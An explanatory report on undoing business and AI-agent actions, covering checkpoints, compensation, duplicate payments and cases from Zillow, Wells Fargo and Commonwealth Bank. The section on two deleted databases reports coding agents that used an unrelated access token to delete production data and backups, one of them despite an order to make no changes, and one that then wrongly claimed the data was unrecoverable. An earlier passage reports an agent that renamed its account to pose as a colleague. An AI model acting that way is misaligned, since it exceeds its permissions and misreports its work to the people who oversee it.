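| 2 | Give the parcel to the courier | Recall the parcel | Cost of two journeys |
| 3 | Email the customer that the parcel is on its way | Email a correction | The customer has read both emails |

The distributor's software starts with step 3 and sends the correction. It then tries to recall the parcel, but the courier delivered it an hour ago. The next step is the refund, which the software is set to pay only once the goods are on their way back, so the saga is stuck. The customer has an unsuitable product and an email cancelling the order, but hasn't got the €900 back.

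In Korth and colleagues' theory, a compensation must complete once it has begun, because it makes no sense to cancel a cancellation. In practice, a compensation that relies on a courier can fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes a compensation as a separate operation, with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. The distributor therefore needs a plan for each compensation that might fail. It could book a collection from the customer's address, and if that fails too, pass the case to a named person with a deadline. Since the sealant could damage a roof, that person might phone the customer first and pay the refund without waiting for the parcel.

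Firms can also put the step that is hardest to undo last. If the distributor had shipped substitutes a day after the order, it could have stopped this parcel in its own warehouse. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, recommend postponing irreversible steps for the same reason. They argue that only different tools or workflows, not a better AI model, can make a completed action easier to undo.

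### Why a restarted agent may pay twice

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's own state, so they can return to an earlier point after an error. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what the agent has done in other systems.

Suppose the distributor's purchasing agent pays a supplier's invoice for €4,800 and then crashes. The software restores the agent from a checkpoint saved just before the payment. The restored agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again.

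Ordinary payment software avoids this by giving each payment a unique reference. If the software repeats the request with the same reference, the bank ignores the duplicate. *ACRFence* (2026) explains why this protection can fail with language models. After the restart, the model writes the request from scratch and may produce a different reference, so the bank accepts the second payment as new. The paper lists related problems in several agent products, including an undo function in the coding tool Cursor that also reversed the work of unrelated agents.

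The distributor can prevent most duplicate payments as follows:

1. Let ordinary software create the payment reference, and save it outside the agent's checkpoint before sending the request.
2. After a crash, ask the bank whether it has a payment with that reference.
3. If it has none, send the request again with the same reference.

An error message doesn't justify a second payment attempt, because the bank may have made the payment before the connection failed. The procedure also relies on the bank to reject duplicate payments. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* points out that the sender's log can't replace this check. If the bank doesn't check for duplicates, somebody should look at the account before the agent tries again.

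Restoring a checkpoint often fails to help even when no money is involved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs of AI agents. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence of the error before the run failed, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

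Wang and colleagues describe a simulated office run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent's checkpoint would have left the account with the wrong name. The percentages need some caution because a language model classified the errors and most of the runs involved answering test questions rather than doing business tasks.

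### What agent research offers

Researchers have proposed several ways to make agents' actions easier to undo, some of which check beforehand whether an action can be reversed. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse a proposed action. The program scores each step from 0 to 1, uses the lowest score for the whole sequence, and blocks the action if that score is below 0.8.

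Kang and colleagues tested the program with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but five did worse on the retail tasks, where one model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Kang and colleagues note that task scores don't measure how much harm the program prevented. Still, the results suggest a drawback, because a business has to ship goods and make payments even though it can't fully undo either.

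Asking a person for approval is less restrictive, but it can produce many requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to recorded runs of an agent in similar simulations. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent succeeded, 651 would have needed at least one approval. Staff who receive that many requests may start to approve them in bulk.

Other methods act after something has gone wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs each action an agent takes and pairs it with a tool that can reverse it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If an action fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the reversing tools in an order that accounts for dependencies between actions. If a reversal fails, it tells the user.

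In one test, Perera and colleagues had an agent book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. Agents using RAC succeeded in two of three attempts, those using an older saga-based method in one, and ordinary agents in none. When the researchers repeated the test with a more advanced model, every method failed in all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the methods, but they show that automatic compensation can fail.

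RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no compensation for that tool. This is dangerous for a firm, because irreversible actions have no compensation either. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat unknown tools as irreversible.

Zhai and colleagues propose a method for handling a user's changes to the instructions while an agent is working. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes or compensates for everything from that point on, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as starting again, and the agent discarded only about a fifteenth as many completed steps. But the method also undoes later actions unrelated to the conflict. For customer 0583, it would reverse the delivery fee waiver, which is outside the affected set because there was an independent reason for it.

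All these tests used simulated tools or recorded runs. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well agents recover from faults, also runs entirely in simulated software. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, only 27 of 435 works offered a way to roll back decisions affected by stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after that information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues caution that their collection does not cover the whole field, but they searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so where they looked is unlikely to be the only reason they found so little.

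### Two deleted databases

Two well-known incidents, in which an AI agent deleted a database without anyone asking it to, show how recovery can go outside a simulation. They are relevant here only for what happened after the deletion, because neither involved a recommendation that later evidence refuted.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, which ran in Cursor on the model Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem during a routine task. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume,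 so the agent deleted those too.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data could be recovered. Early reports went further and described it as destroyed, but he later confirmed that it had been recovered. PocketOS had to do without the data for more than a day. A copy must have survived somewhere, but by Waghmare and Sufi's requirements the deletion was not restorable, because PocketOS depended on another company to bring the data back.

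In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted his production database even though he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it restored the data.

An agent can be wrong about whether recovery is possible, so a firm should check the backup system itself, preferably before an accident. The distributor could keep one backup with a different company, under a login that none of its agents can use. Every few months, it could restore this backup to a spare computer and check that customer 0583's credit limit is correct and that the latest payments are there.

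## Unwinding commitments to customers, staff and other firms

The credit controller can change customer 0583's limit back to €30,000 in a few seconds. But by the time the agency corrects its report, the roofing company has bought €12,000 of tiles on the higher limit and may have promised a builder to lay them by the end of March. Resetting the limit does not undo the purchase or any promise to the builder. Once other people have acted on a firm's decision, the firm can usually only compensate for the effects, and has to work out whether that is worth the cost.

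### What makes a commitment hard to undo

A contract can prevent a firm from reversing an action even when the evidence against it is conclusive. If the distributor has promised customers their new limits for a full 13-week term, it can't lower one early without breaking the contract, and the customer could claim damages. In some countries, a promise can bind a firm even without a contract if someone has reasonably relied on it.

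A firm can't recover some of the money it spends on a decision. Suppose the distributor builds racks for 5,000 roof windows because of a faulty sales forecast. It may be able to cancel the order for the windows, but it can't return the racks. The cost of the racks shouldn't influence whether it cancels, because it has paid for them either way.

Market prices can also move against the firm, partly because of its own trades. An order for 5,000 windows may raise their price, and selling them all at once will lower it, so the distributor would lose money even if demand had stayed the same.

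The most lasting damage often comes from the changes people make in response to a decision. An employee who receives notice may move to another city for work. A family that wrongly loses its home may receive money years later, which can offset some of the harm but cannot undo the move or the children's change of schools.

These obstacles usually grow with time, so a firm that suspects an error can ask the other side to wait while it checks. The distributor could phone the roofing company on the day the agency's correction arrives and ask it not to place any more orders on credit for a week.

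### Zillow's forecasts

In 2018, the US property website Zillow launched Zillow Offers, a service through which owners could request a cash offer for their home. Zillow would buy the home, renovate it and resell it. Zillow (2021) told investors on a call that it had to forecast home sale prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to keep its average result within two percentage points of breaking even.

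The forecasts were wrong in both directions. Zillow made 5.76% on the homes it sold in the second quarter of 2021, but expected to lose between 5% and 7%, before interest, in the fourth quarter. Its annual report, *Form 10-K*, gives an average selling price of $387,600 for 2021. On a home at that price, the second-quarter gain would be about $22,300 and the expected fourth-quarter loss between $19,400 and $27,100.

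Zillow's gain in the second quarter was evidence of bad forecasting, since it was almost three times as far from break-even as the company's target allowed. A trigger that covered errors in both directions would have fired then, before the largest purchases. Firms seldom investigate a profit, and Zillow expanded instead. Fortune (2022) reports that Zillow Offers contributed to a record $52 million profit in the first quarter, which made the company more confident. The segment that contained Zillow Offers still lost about $118 million before tax in the first half of the year, after overheads.

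Forecasting was hard partly because Zillow couldn't be sure what a home was currently worth. Half of its public estimates of current value for homes that were not on the market were off by more than 7.26%. Only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow, and owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. A firm whose pricing model is right on average can therefore still overpay for the homes it buys.

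### Buying homes after the decision to stop

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). At the end of September, it compared the cost of the homes it held with what it expected to receive for them after selling costs. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) reported a resulting write-down of about $304 million, which was about 7.5% of the homes' cost. After the write-down, Zillow's *Form 10-Q* listed the homes at $3.76 billion, up from $0.49 billion nine months earlier.

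| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2021 | Zillow announces that it will sign no more contracts to buy homes that year |
| 2 November 2021 | The board decides to close Zillow Offers |
| 31 December 2021 | Zillow still has $108.7 million of agreed purchases to complete |
| 31 January 2022 | It has completed all of them |
| Early February 2022 | It has sold, or agreed terms for, more than 85% of the homes it expected to resell after the decision to close |
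| 30 September 2022 | None of the closed business's assets remain on its books |

Zillow kept buying homes for up to 15 weeks after it stopped signing contracts. When it decided to close the business, it held about 9,800 homes and had another 8,200 under contract, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by RISMedia (2021). An exposure formula that counts the actions a firm takes before the alarm should therefore include signed contracts as well as completed purchases.

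Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. That is roughly $30,000 for each of the 8,200 contracts. Breaking a contract would have saved money only if the damages and the harm to Zillow's reputation cost less than that. Many sellers would also have suffered, because nearly two-thirds of sellers in Zillow's 2021 survey were buying another home at the same time. Angering thousands of sellers would have hurt Zillow's online services for people moving house, its only profitable segment in 2021.

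Zillow took most of a year to sell the homes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), citing Bloomberg, reported that Zillow had offered about 7,000 of them to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. In the fourth quarter of 2021, it sold $3.3 billion of homes, more than in the previous nine months combined. Zillow (2023) told shareholders that it began 2022 with 10,000 homes and ended the year with none.

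The annual report puts the write-downs for 2021 at $407.9 million. In November, Zillow had forecast losses of $544 million to $569 million, though the two figures may not cover the same losses. The segment also had $71.2 million in impairment and restructuring costs that year, mainly for severance pay and ending contracts. About 2,000 of Zillow's 8,000 employees lost their jobs. Zillow's *Notice Pursuant to WARN Act* (2021), a letter to Colorado officials, attributed permanent job losses in the state to the closure of Zillow Offers.

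### Who set the prices

Zillow's account of unpredictable prices may be incomplete, because people as well as software influenced its offers. Shareholders sued the company, alleging that it had misled them about the business. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises their complaint and allowed them to sue as a group, but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

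The shareholders allege that Zillow fell behind its competitors and started a programme called "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Managers then allegedly added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's prices. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and the shareholders accuse Zillow of attributing this to better pricing models and strong demand without mentioning the overlays. They also allege that Zillow cut the size of renovation jobs and the rates it paid for them. Many contractors took on less work or refused new projects, so unsold homes piled up.

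The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld the order. Zillow had argued, among other things, that it first revealed the "manual overlays" on 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period covered by the lawsuit. This implies that Zillow used overlays, but not that they were as large or as common as the shareholders allege. In January 2026, the appeals court refused to rehear the case, according to the appendix to Zillow's (2026) petition to the US Supreme Court. In August, Zillow (2026) was still arguing to the Supreme Court that the lower courts had applied the wrong test.

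If the allegation is true, a 7% overlay on the algorithm's price could account for most or all of the loss on some homes. But without the overlay, the owners might have refused the offers, and Zillow wouldn't have bought the homes. A firm that records both the recommended and final prices can investigate whether overlays caused its losses. If homes bought at the algorithm's price broke even and those with an overlay lost money, the managers' changes are the more likely cause. If the firm records only the final price, it might replace a sound model and keep adding the overlays that caused the losses.

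### Wells Fargo and the refused borrowers

Zillow bore most of its own losses, but a firm's mistakes can also harm people who had no say in them. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, used software to check which struggling borrowers qualified for loan modifications (easier mortgage terms). The software applied a fixed calculation and was not AI, but if a firm discovers that an AI system has wrongly refused customers, it has to correct those refusals in the same way.

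The software overestimated the legal fees of foreclosure, in which a lender takes back a home, so some borrowers who qualified for a loan modification appeared not to. In August 2018, the bank disclosed that it had wrongly refused, or failed to offer, modifications to about 625 customers, about 400 of whom later lost their homes. National Mortgage News notes that the bank had corrected the problem in October 2015, almost three years earlier.

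Three months later, the numbers rose to 870 wrongful refusals and about 545 foreclosures (Fortune, 2018). The bank said in a filing that a wider review had found related errors in the maximum fees the software allowed. These errors affected accounts in foreclosure between March 2010 and April 2018, when the bank introduced new controls. The filing is quoted in *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* by Gibbs Law Group, which represents plaintiffs.

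The 2015 correction left other faults in place, and the first search for affected customers missed 245 of them. A firm that finds one fault in a calculation should check the neighbouring parts before it reports how many people were affected. It should also contact the people it already knows about without waiting for the final count, because some may still be able to keep their homes.

*Wells Fargo Faces Tax Credit Probes, New Problems with Mortgage Borrowers* (LaCapra and Schroeder, 2018) reports that by August 2018 Wells Fargo had set aside $8 million for the first 625 borrowers. This averages $12,800 each, which seems little for a lost home, although the bank could pay some customers more than others. A Reuters report reposted by The Wealth Advisor adds that the bank gave each customer a single contact person and offered free mediation.

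Wells Fargo said there was no clear cause and effect between its error and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). This is partly right, because some borrowers would have fallen behind again even with a modified loan. If 40% of modified loans fail anyway, about 327 of the 545 families would have kept their homes, but nobody can tell which ones. If each family had to prove it was one of them, hardly any would receive compensation. The bank can avoid this injustice by paying all 545 families either their full losses or 60% of those losses, to match the chance each had of keeping its home.

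US regulators later took action over wider failings in the bank's treatment of mortgage customers. In September 2021, the OCC fined Wells Fargo $250 million, partly for deficiencies in how it handled borrowers in difficulty. In December 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the bank had improperly denied thousands of loan modifications over at least seven years, and had known of the problem for years before addressing it. The bureau ordered more than $2 billion in redress across several products, including nearly $200 million for mortgage customers. The order covers more failings than the fee error, so its figures don't show what the 870 customers received.

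### Commonwealth Bank and the voice bot

Firms can reverse a decision much more cheaply before people have acted on it. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of these were in customer service, where an AI voice system had started answering incoming calls. The dispute was about how much work the voice system had taken over, and nothing suggests that an AI system recommended the cuts.

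The bank claimed that the system had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. That is only about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 roles, which looks low for a full-time job, although the calls may have been long or the bank may have counted other savings. The Finance Sector Union disputed that calls had fallen at all, and its *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones.

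The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank conceded that workloads had increased and that it still needed the roles, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which cites the Australian Financial Review. Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, quotes the bank's admission that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose to stay, move to another role or leave.

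Because the bank reversed the decision within weeks, it could still offer the employees their old jobs. A few months later, it might have had to recruit and train replacements. But the union's national secretary, quoted in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, said the employees had already been through weeks of unnecessary stress, not knowing whether they could pay their bills.

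The union is a party to the dispute, so its account of the call volumes is not independent. But the bank could have settled the question before announcing anything by comparing total calls, waiting times and overtime before and after it installed the voice system. Overtime is especially useful because staff may receive fewer calls but spend longer on each one.

### When reversal is worth its cost

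For most business decisions, reversing an action is justified when the expected harm avoided exceeds the expected cost of the reversal. Only future harm and future costs count. Defaults that have already happened are excluded because the distributor can't avoid them by withdrawing credit now.

Suppose the distributor had no early trigger and raised all 2,000 limits. As the first terms end, it has to decide which increases to renew for another 13 weeks. It now expects 5% of these customers to default, so withdrawing an increase avoids an average loss of €150 (€500 in defaults less the €350 margin).

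Withdrawal also has a cost, because some customers will take their business elsewhere. Each customer who leaves costs the distributor €6,000 in future profit. The risk depends on what the customer has done with the higher limit:

- About 1,200 customers have no orders that rest on it. The distributor expects 1% of them to leave, at an average cost of €60 per withdrawal. This is less than €150, so it should withdraw these increases.
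- The other 800 have signed orders that they can't fulfil without it. The distributor expects 5% of them to leave, at an average cost of €300. This is more than €150, so it should leave these increases in place.

| Plan for the next term | Loss on increases left in place | Cost of customers who leave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew all 2,000 | €300,000 | None | €300,000 |
| Withdraw all 2,000 | None | €312,000 | €312,000 |
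| Withdraw 1,200, renew 800 | €120,000 | €72,000 | €192,000 |

Withdrawing every increase would cost more than doing nothing, even though every increase loses money on average. The €108,000 saving comes from treating the two groups differently, which requires the links between limits and orders in the distributor's records. For simplicity, the table counts all 2,000 customers as still trading, although some will have defaulted in their first term.

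Whether withdrawal is worthwhile for the 1,200 customers depends on three estimates. At a 5% default rate, it is worthwhile if fewer than 2.5% of them leave (€150 divided by €6,000). If 1% leave, the default rate must be above 4.1%. For the 800 with signed orders, it would have to exceed 6.5%. The distributor should therefore check late payments in each group separately, since customers who have used more of their credit may carry more risk.

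The third estimate is how likely the 5% rate is in the first place. If the true rate is still 2%, each increase earns €150, and withdrawing it gives up this gain as well as losing customers. With a probability *q* that the rate is 5% and 1 − *q* that it is 2%, withdrawal pays for the 1,200 if:

*q* × €150 − (1 − *q*) × €150 > €60

This requires *q* to be above 70%. The 11 defaults in week 14 raise it from the assumed 5% to about 78%, which is just enough, and the nine in week 15 raise it to about 97%. Waiting the extra week would make the decision much safer, but the customers whose terms end in week 14 need an answer immediately. The distributor could extend their existing limits for that week.

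The distributor can also compromise between withdrawal and renewal. If a customer with signed orders provides a bank guarantee for €4,000, a default costs the distributor only €6,000. At a 5% default rate, the increase then earns €50 on average. For customers who can't get a guarantee, the distributor could keep the higher limit until they have fulfilled their orders and lower it afterwards, when fewer are likely to leave.

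### Duties that don't depend on the cost

The rule can give the wrong answer if the firm counts only its own money. Wells Fargo's customers, for instance, suffered most of the harm from its refusals, so a bank that compared the cost of redress with only its own savings would conclude that it should do nothing. The expected harm has to include harm to employees, customers and other people outside the firm.

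A rule that weighs the cost of reversing a decision against the harm to everyone affected can still give the wrong answer. Suppose an AI system refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnic origin, and she gets a loan on the same terms from another bank the next day. She loses almost no money, while reviewing her case and others like it will cost the first bank €50,000, so under the rule the bank should let the refusal stand. But discrimination is unlawful even when the victim finds another lender, and the expense doesn't release the bank from its duty to correct the practice.

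The firm should therefore meet its legal duties first and use the rule for the choices that remain. The bank must deal with the unlawful refusals, but it can compare costs when deciding whether to phone or write to the applicants, or how many extra staff to hire for the review. It should take legal advice on its exact duty, because the required remedy varies by country and type of decision.

Some laws excuse a firm from one step if the burden is too great, but not from another. Under the GDPR, people have a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and the firm can't refuse merely because the correction costs more than the error. The firm must also tell anyone it passed the data to about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

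Contracts can also prevent a reversal that the rule would favour, which is why the distributor's calculation is for the next credit term. If it has promised customers their limits until the end of the current term, it has to keep the promise, negotiate or accept that it may owe damages.

### Escalation of commitment

A firm that has the evidence and authority to reverse a decision may still put more money into it, which researchers call escalation of commitment. Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) reports the classic experiment, in which 240 business students played a senior executive of a fictional company.

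Half the students first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. The other half learned that another executive had made this choice. All the students saw the following years' results, showing that the chosen division had either improved or declined. They then divided a further $20 million between the two divisions.

Students who had made the first choice and saw it fail gave their division about $13 million of the $20 million. The other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Giving a declining division more money isn't necessarily a mistake, because it may need the money. But students who saw the same decline and had not made the first choice gave it much less, so personal responsibility seems to have made the difference, perhaps because the students wanted to prove that they had been right.

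Later tests gave mixed results. *Escalation Bias* (J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues, 1993) found little evidence of the effect in marketing decisions, across seven comparisons with 365 participants. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, 2012) combined many studies and found more escalation among people responsible for the first decision. The effect is probably real but depends on the situation.

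Evidence from banks is closer to the distributor's problem. *Escalation at the Credit Window*, by Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997), followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. The new managers had not approved these loans and could admit that the loans had failed. The study wasn't an experiment, so other changes that came with new management may have contributed.

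One remedy is to let somebody else, such as the finance director, decide which increases to withdraw, but staff can evade it. Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied a bank that increased monitoring and changed the decision maker when a borrower's risk rating worsened. These measures reduced escalation, but staff also became reluctant to give borrowers the ratings that triggered them. The distributor should therefore base the handover on data from its accounts system, such as a count of late invoices, rather than on the credit manager's opinion.

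A firm can also change how it judges its managers. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) found that people committed less to a failing product if they had set minimum targets beforehand, or if they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. Judging the decision process also guards against outcome bias. A manager who knows that a well-documented decision won't end her career has less reason to defend it after it fails.

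Escalation isn't inevitable. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, had co-founded the company, was its largest individual shareholder and had backed Zillow Offers from the start, but he closed the business about two weeks after the first public pause. On the November call, he said Zillow could have blamed extraordinary events, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to expect no more surprises. If the allegations about overlays are true, however, Zillow had earlier responded to missed growth targets by paying more for homes.

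### Fear of liability

A firm that tells 870 customers in writing that it wrongly refused them gives each one evidence for a lawsuit, so its lawyers may advise it to fix the software and wait for complaints. This may or may not explain Wells Fargo's delay, but waiting is risky because the harm can grow and the firm may later have to explain its silence to a regulator.

The best-known evidence on early disclosure comes from medicine. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the years before and after the change. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts, and lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75. The study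 had no control group, so other factors may have caused the declines.

Apologies alone may not have the same effect. Many US states have passed laws that prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues (2019) found in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* that these laws did not generally reduce doctors' risk of being sued, and increased it for doctors who don't perform surgery. An apology may alert patients to an error without giving them a reason to settle. This suggests a firm should have an offer of redress ready when it discloses a mistake, although neither study examined business decisions.

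The distributor's letter to each customer who loses an increase can be brief, but it should give the new limit, the date it starts, the reason, and whom to call about orders that depend on the old limit. If the reason is a report from a credit agency, the letter should name the agency so that the customer can dispute the report. Some of the 1,200 customers will have signed orders that the distributor didn't know about, and the credit controller should be able to restore their limits on the same day.

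### Paying for a reversal

Firms that budget for a new AI system often don't budget for undoing its mistakes. The department that has to pay for a reversal may not have the money, and the losses that the reversal prevents don't appear in anyone's accounts. Zillow could afford to complete the home purchases it had agreed to because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. A smaller firm that had bought as many homes relative to its size might have had to sell them immediately for whatever it could get.

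The distributor can put money aside while the programme still looks profitable. Its selective withdrawal costs €72,000 in lost customers, or €36 for each of the 2,000 increases, about a tenth of the €350 margin. The distributor could hold back €36 per increase from the sales department's results until each customer's term has ended, then release whatever it hasn't needed. Since sales staff would lose part of their margin whenever the firm had to withdraw credit, they would also have a reason to report late payers early.

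The distributor can also make future commitments cheaper to undo. The letter announcing an increase could describe the extra €10,000 as a trial for one term and ask customers to check with the credit controller before signing a large order that depends on it. Some customers would find this less attractive, and the distributor might sell a little less. But if the letter reduced the number of customers with dependent orders from 800 to 400, withdrawing the other 1,600 increases would save €144,000 a term instead of €108,000.
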